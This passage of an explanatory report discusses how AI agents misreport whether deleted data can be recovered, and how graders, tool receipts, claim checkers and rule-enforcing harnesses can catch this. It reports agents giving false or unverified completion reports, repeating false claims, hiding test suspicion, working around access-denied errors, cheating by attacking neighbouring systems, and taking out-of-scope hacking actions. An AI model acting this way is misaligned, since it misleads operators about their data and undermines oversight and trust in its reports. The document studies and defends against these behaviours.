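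For the boat firm, the request might be "List every place you didn't check before you said the data was gone." An agent whose run record shows a search of one folder could answer that correctly, even if its first message implied a wider search. But the owner would have to see the confession before acting on the first message, or the harness would have to request it automatically. A confession also doesn't help when the agent has been misled. If the command returned an empty list because of missing permissions, and the agent accepted that result, it has nothing to confess. And since Mao and colleagues found that agents under pressure accept blame for faults they didn't cause, the grader must penalize false confessions as heavily as false denials.

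### Graders that can't see the backups

The scoring argument depends on someone knowing the right answer. In much of a model's training, another model or a person grades the agent's message by how good it seems. "The records are permanently lost, and here is a plan to rebuild them" may look more competent than "I can't see your hosting dashboard." A grader who can't see the dashboard either can't tell that the first answer is wrong.

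It doesn't take much of this to cancel the penalty. Suppose a wrong answer costs 9 points when the grader notices it, and earns 1 point, like a right answer, when the grader doesn't. If the grader notices a share d of the wrong answers, an agent that answers with confidence p expects

1 − 10d(1 − p)

points. At 70% confidence, that comes to 1 − 3d. A perfect grader gives the expected −2. A grader who notices only 30% of the errors gives +0.1, so guessing beats "I don't know" again, despite a penalty that looked severe.

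In tests with unreliable tools or impossible coding tasks, OpenAI found cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning included the fact that its tools weren't available, and sometimes a plan to disclose this, but its final message presented unverified work as finished. OpenAI doesn't say why. One possible explanation is that graders had rewarded final messages that sounded complete, regardless of the reasoning before them. The finding also means that graders have to assess the message the user will read, without giving credit for good intentions in the reasoning.

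Strict graders can also make an agent too cautious. Writing about automatic code review, OpenAI warns that a model trained too hard to score well with its grader may produce overly cautious or stylised text that frustrates users. A recovery agent could learn to end every answer with "I haven't checked your hosting provider," even when the owner has granted it access and it has checked.

A recovery report can be mostly true and still be wrong about whether the data can be recovered. GPT-5.5's individual factual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims in each one. If a grader scored the share of true claims in a recovery report, an agent could falsely say "there are no backups", add ten safe, true statements about the deletion command, and score 10 out of 11. The grader should first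 find the sentence the owner will act on, and score that.

A grader used in training can have information that nobody has in a real incident. OpenAI makes the same point about code review, where its training checks can use extra facts about the task. For example, the people who build an exercise around a fictional boat firm know whether a snapshot exists and which places the agent's tools can reach. The grader can compare the answer with those facts and ignore how confident it sounds. It can give no credit for "I haven't checked your hosting provider" in runs where the agent had the access to check. A program could also supply part of the score by comparing claims with the run record. Vague answers are still hard to interpret correctly, but a grader can treat an answer as wrong if the owner couldn't act on it.

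### Agents that suspect a test

A model might report honestly in tests because it suspects that someone is grading it. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, saw signs of this suspicion in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one of its tasks, Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when the testers asked about the work afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or held back a correction. Apollo, which had three days for the whole evaluation, concluded that because Astra showed signs of suspicion so often, the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence in either direction.

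*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model only pretending to share its developers' aims could pass many of the tests OpenAI published. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on the same site, objects to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from scores on everyday tasks, and accuses Anthropic of having done the same.

The second objection has less force here. Accurate reporting after a deletion is an everyday matter, so a test on everyday deletions is the right way to measure it, whatever the model's deeper aims. The first objection can be partly checked against the numbers. In the comparison on employees' coding tasks, 9.6% of Astra's runs showed signs of suspicion. If none of those runs was flagged for minor misbehaviour, and without the suspicion they would have been flagged at Sol's rate of 19.46%, Astra's rate would rise by 1.9 percentage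 points to 15.5%, still a fifth lower than Sol's. For serious misbehaviour, OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had shown suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

Both calculations count only the suspicion that a model writes down. If Astra had suspected a test in 30% of the runs without writing it down, the first calculation would show no improvement. This is plausible given Apollo's figures and OpenAI's own finding that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. But the sessions in OpenAI's comparison began as real work, which should make suspicion less common than in Apollo's invented scenarios.

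It is fairly easy to test agents' claims about recovery without the agents realizing they are being tested. A company could copy one of its real systems, including the untidy folders and half-documented backups, and let an agent do ordinary maintenance on the copy until something goes wrong. It could also ask agents about recovery after real accidents and score their answers once it knew the outcomes. Real accidents would be too rare to use for training, but if agents did much worse in them than in the exercises, the company would know not to trust the exercises.

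### From the agent's own work to somebody else's backups

The hardest objection is that training an agent to report honestly on its own work may not make its claims about backups accurate. Training can teach an agent to reread its run record before it reports on its work, but the record may contain nothing useful about other people's backups. An agent that had learned only to stay faithful to the record could correctly say that it ran a deletion command and saw no backups, and still wrongly infer from this that none exist.

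OpenAI sees some evidence that GPT-6 Astra's behaviour improved generally, not just in the situations used in training. In a test built after Astra's training had finished, the agent meets a barrier such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another test, the agent faced an extremely hard or impossible hacking exercise and could cheat by attacking a neighbouring system. Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI hadn't trained Astra on this kind of opportunity to cheat, only against cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It adds that a zero on one test doesn't show that the model will respect every limit elsewhere.

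Other results suggest that careful behavior carries over unevenly from one situation to another. GPT-5.3-Codex got better at preserving users' edits but worse at undoing its own. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises whose rules didn't mention the internet, and it took out-of-scope actions, such as attacking open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules excluded internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The model could evidently hold back, but it did so far more reliably when the limit was explicit. By analogy, an agent may be careless about backups that its instructions don't mention, even if it is scrupulous about those they do.

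All of these tests except GPT-5.3-Codex's concern forbidden actions, but an agent making a claim about recovery usually has no instruction to disobey. It has to notice that it doesn't know whether the data can be recovered. The safest course is therefore to train agents on recovery claims directly rather than rely on general honesty.

A training set could use many small systems that vary in whether a copy of the lost data exists and whether the agent can see it, as in the previous section's test. In some, only a simulated support desk would have a copy, and it would reply if the user wrote to it. The agent would get the most points for finding a copy or correctly ruling one out, and fewer for sending the user to the right place when it could do neither. It would lose 9 points for wrongly saying the data was gone.

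The main danger is that the model would memorise where the copies are. If it found an automatic snapshot in every exercise on one database, it could learn to claim that a snapshot exists whenever it saw that database. The builders could guard against this by training the model on seven hosting companies and testing it on three others. They could also change a company's rules between training and testing. For example, they could use Replit's change to what its rollback restores, which a model would get right only if it had learned to open the documentation.

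Training can't remove the limit that follows from the proof by Zhao and colleagues, but it can teach an agent that can't see a dashboard to say "I can't tell, so please look here" instead of saying the data is gone. Read-only permission to list backups would help more where the operator can safely grant it, because the agent could then answer the question.

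## Checking agents' claims from outside the model

Even a well-trained agent can be wrong about a backup, so developers also check agents' claims with software outside the model. They can give the agent current facts before it answers, match each claim to a recorded tool result, or have a separate program judge the agent's report before the operator reads it.

### Giving the agent current facts

Suppose the boat firm's owner asks whether the firm can undo a deletion. The harness searches the hosting company's documentation for pages on recovery and adds them to the prompt. It then requests a live list of the account's snapshots and adds that too before the model answers.

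After Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, Masad said in a statement quoted by LatestLY that the company was rolling out a fix to "force" a documentation search. Analytics India Magazine also described the access to documentation as mandatory. In its release note of August 1, 2025, Replit announced that the agent had access to the full documentation and could use it to answer questions about Replit's features, but didn't mention a mandatory search. Plushcap's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, a summary of a Replit blog post, mentions only an improved ability to consult documentation before responding. Replit therefore deployed the access, but may not have made the search compulsory. None of these announcements includes figures on whether the agent's answers about rollbacks became more accurate.

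An agent that can read the documentation may still answer from general knowledge, but some evidence suggests that agents do look things up when they can. CNCF's *What 1,192 agent conversations taught us about knowledge base search* (2026) describes an agent with about 30 tools for working with its own platform and one for searching documentation and support pages. In those conversations, the agent used the search tool almost as much as all the others combined, though this doesn't show whether its answers were right.

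Product documentation alone may not be enough to establish whether an operator's data can be recovered, because that can depend on the account's plan. Replit keeps 28 days of history for production databases on its Pro and Teams plans and seven days on Core, and a customer who moves from Pro to Core drops to seven. An agent that has read Replit's documentation must still look up the operator's plan before it can tell them whether a deletion from ten days ago is recoverable.

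The pages also go out of date. An older copy of Replit's recovery page lists only point-in-time restore for production databases. In September 2026, Replit added scheduled backups, which create one full restore point a day if the customer turns them on (Replit, 2026). An agent using the old page would miss this recovery option, and even with the new page it wouldn't know whether the customer had turned on the backups.

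A live list of existing backups fills some of these gaps. In August 2026 the database host Supabase fixed a fault in the job that schedules its customers' daily backups. According to Supabase's *Fixed daily backups occasionally skipped due to a scheduling timeout* (2026), the job sometimes ran out of time while checking which projects were due. It then silently skipped a ten-minute window, and every project due in that window missed that day's backup. An agent relying on the documentation would have told those customers that they had a backup from that day, while the list would have shown that it was missing.

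Lists of snapshots can be wrong too. For example, the AWS console wrongly showed Grigorev that he had none. In the PocketOS case, Railway's documentation and dashboard were both misleading, so giving them to the agent would have reinforced its false claim that the deletion was irreversible.

### Matching claims to tool results

An agent can have the right facts in its prompt and still misreport them. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes a system that compares what the agent writes with what its tools returned:

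1. The model requests a tool call, and the harness runs it.
2. The harness writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, key facts from the output, and short codes computed from the input and output. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model can't see.
3. The model receives the output and the receipt's identifier. It writes its answer and tags each claim with a receipt and a type, such as direct tool output, inference, outside source or absence ("nothing found").
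4. A program looks up each receipt, checks the signature, and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts.
5. The user sees the answer with a trust label, ranging from fully verified to ungrounded.

The signature prevents the model from inventing a receipt for a command that never ran. If the boat firm's agent wrote "the backup has 12,000 rows" and the receipt recorded 9,000, the program would catch the mismatch.

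Basu tested the system on 1,800 scripted answers in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 91.3% of false claims that a search found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It was weaker on inferences presented as facts (82.3%) and invented sources (78.4%). Basu gives 91% as the overall rate, but the six kinds of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. The system raised false alarms on 4% of the clean answers and added less than 15 milliseconds.

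These errors were fairly easy to catch because Basu made them by altering correct answers, such as by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". The system also depends on models tagging their own claims, which they did in about 85–92% of answers. It treats untagged answers as ungrounded.

The check on absence claims is the most relevant to recovery, but it has a serious gap. When an agent claims "there are no backups", the program confirms only that the cited tool call returned zero results. Grigorev's empty list of snapshots would have passed. The receipt shows that the command listed no snapshots, but the operator still has to find out whether the command could list every existing snapshot.

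### Judging the report against the record

Receipts work best for counts and names. Checking a sentence such as "everything is back to normal" takes some judgement, and a second model can do it. Yang and colleagues, who found unfaithful claims in 37% of the work reports they sampled, built FaithDetector for this purpose using GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the run record up to that point, picks out the checkable claims and compares each with the record. It looks for the kinds of error the researchers had found in earlier reports, such as treating an intermediate step as proof of the final result. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the relevant excerpts and its reasons.

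The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims they had already labelled, from 409 reports. The baseline was the same model, given the same records and simply asked to find any unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
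| F1 for faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is low if either of them is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes. It stops a detector from scoring well just by calling everything faithful, which would be right for most claims. But a macro-F1 of 93% doesn't mean that FaithDetector caught 93% of the unfaithful claims. It caught 87%, and about one in 30 of the claims it let through was unfaithful.

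That is too many to rely on a claim such as "I have a good backup". The boat firm could sensibly skip a $100 restore test only if that claim was at least 99.8% reliable. The comparison is loose, since an unfaithful claim can still turn out to be true. The evaluation also left out claims that the annotators couldn't settle from the record.

Some of FaithDetector's false alarms would be useful in a recovery. In one report, an agent wrote that an installation command had created a file. The annotators accepted this because the command normally creates the file, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. An operator about to delete a table should want the same flag on a claim that a backup file exists because the backup command ran.

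Yang and colleagues suggest running such checks before the agent delivers its report, but they haven't tested how this affects users' decisions or how much delay it adds.

### Allowing only what fixed rules permit

A harness can also block a conclusion until the agent has completed specified checks. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a system that does this. Before the agent starts, a person or a model writes down which combinations of checks are enough for each conclusion, and the system locks these rules. A separate program records each check as true, false or unknown. If the agent requests a conclusion without completing one of the permitted combinations, the program blocks it. The program also lists checks for the agent that could still justify a stronger conclusion, and can run them itself if the agent stops early. The user sees text from fixed templates, so the agent can't add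 a claim in its own words.

The test used 480 tasks built from public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and financial filings. An agent running Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small model from 2024, saw the rules and its own results but could report any conclusion. It gave unjustified conclusions on 26.7% of tasks, including 67 cases in which its own results had ruled out every permitted combination. The same model gave no unjustified conclusions when PRIME enforced the rules.

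The unrestricted agent had more information but wasn't more careful. The agent with no access to the rules gave unjustified conclusions on only 13.0% of tasks, partly because it reached a conclusion less often.

With refusal alone, agents scored 30.1 out of a possible 59.2 on these tasks, because they settled for weak conclusions when further checks would have justified stronger ones. Pointing the agent to useful checks raised the score to 45.5, and running the remaining checks automatically raised it to 59.2.

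Khosravi and Huo acknowledge that the zero result follows from the design of the test. The rules PRIME enforced were also the standard for judging its answers, and simple programs read the facts without error. The guarantee assumes that a trustworthy program records results faithfully and that the templates express only permitted conclusions. Even then, a conclusion can be false if the rules or the recorded facts are wrong. When the researchers had a model judge written evidence in 240 tasks, 4.6% of PRIME's conclusions were unjustified. Requiring a second judgement that agreed with the first reduced this to 0.8% but added 1.2 model calls per task.

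### One report under each check

Suppose the boat firm's agent reorganises the customer table. It counts 12,000 customers, exports them to a file in the project folder, and replaces the table with a new one. The export tool stops at its limit of 10,000 rows and prints "10,000 rows exported", with no error. The hosting company has a snapshot from 2 a.m., but the agent hasn't looked for it. The agent writes in its draft report, "The backup completed and the old table can be restored."

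The harness could run each check separately. For the rule-based check, someone has decided that "the old table can be restored" needs a successful restore test of either a complete export or a snapshot. If every check works as designed, the results are:

| Check | "The backup completed" | "The old table can be restored" |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and a live list | Open, because the hosting company doesn't list files in the project folder | Partly confirmed, because the list includes an untested 2 a.m. snapshot |
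| Receipts | Confirmed, because the export ran without an error | Open, because this is only an inference from the export |
| Judging against the record | Rejected, because 2,000 customers are missing | Rejected, because the export is incomplete and nobody has tried a restore |
| Fixed rules | Rejected as worded, but "an export of 10,000 customers exists" would pass | Blocked until the agent has restored and checked the snapshot |

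The receipt contains the number 10,000, but the draft report gives no number to compare with it. A vaguer report can therefore pass a check that a more specific one would fail. Basu's system confirms that an inference starts from a real tool result, but it doesn't assess the reasoning.

The judge is right to reject the second claim on the evidence in the record, even though the snapshot may well restore nearly all of the old table. If the harness deleted the sentence, the owner would not learn about the snapshot. The harness should instead return the objection to the agent with the live list. The agent could then write: "The export has only 10,000 of the 12,000 customers. Your hosting company lists a snapshot from 2 a.m., which nobody has tested. Please keep both until we have restored one of them."

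### When the report says nothing is left

These checks can catch a claim that clearly goes beyond the evidence. If Lemkin's agent never looked at the stored versions, a judge with the full record should have rejected its claim to have destroyed them all. But none of the checks can establish from a log that every recovery route is closed, because even when an agent has searched carefully and found nothing, the log shows only the places it searched.

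A rule-based system would need a complete list of places to check before it let an agent say that data was "gone". If whoever writes the boat firm's rule forgets that the newsletter service may also hold customers' details, the system can approve a false statement even after the agent has completed every check on the list. Khosravi and Huo saw a similar failure when they had a model turn a US regulation on reporting clinical trial results into rules. The rules left out certain deadline extensions, and trials with those extensions accounted for 55 of the 70 unsupported conclusions in a scripted run over 1,999 trials.

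A safer rule would have the agent say "I found no copy in these places", list the places, and name someone who can look elsewhere. The agent would never declare the data "gone" on its own authority.

### Trying the restore or calling the provider

A system can check more than the record of an agent's work by examining the files or database the agent left behind. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, distinguish evidence of what an agent's commands returned from evidence of the current state of the system. Their verifier marks a final result as unverified if only the record supports it, even if the record looks convincing. They tested the verifier on command-line tasks, asking it to choose among five attempts at each. In the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed, it ranked a passing attempt first or joint first in 30. A system that used the same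 model to score only the transcripts succeeded in 24, and the best published version of that system, which used a different model, succeeded in about 28. Allowing ties may have helped the verifier a little.

For a backup, this approach is a restore test, which the operator can also run directly. If the 2 a.m. snapshot loads into a separate database and the result contains 11,988 customers, the owner doesn't need a program to assess what the agent wrote about it. A failed restore is less informative, because it rules out only that copy or that method.

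On some platforms, an operator can easily start checking an agent's claim that no rollback exists. Replit's *Build with Agent* describes a History panel that lists the checkpoints, each with a "Rollback here" button. Clicking the button opens a confirmation window that lists what the rollback will affect, including a checkbox for the database. The operator can look there in under a minute and cancel before anything changes.

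Only the provider can look for copies that customers can't see, and it may be slow to respond. Crane still had no answer from Railway after 30 hours. Replit has made asking easier for some customers. According to Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026), since November 2026 Replit's agent has responded to questions about contacting support by checking for current incidents, documentation and known problems. For customers on the Pro plan, it can then submit a support ticket with debugging details.

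An automatic check takes much less time than most restores or support requests, but even a short delay can matter when there is little time to recover the data. If a database allows eight minutes to undo a table's deletion, a checker that takes two minutes to read the run record uses a quarter of that time. The harness should show the owner any known deadline immediately and run the check in the background.

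A checker also doesn't remove the need to ask the provider. In an earlier invented example, agents told 110 owners that their data was gone, but 10 of them could still have recovered it. Suppose a checker catches 87% of those wrong answers, which is FaithDetector's rate on ordinary coding reports, and lets all 100 correct ones through. About 1.3 of the remaining 101.3 answers would be wrong, so an owner told that their data is gone would still have a 1.3% chance of recovering it. That is about three times the 0.4% chance needed to justify a $200 support request.

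Checks are more useful before a deletion, when a short delay usually does no harm. The harness could block the command that replaces the customer table until a restore test succeeds, whatever the agent says about its backup.
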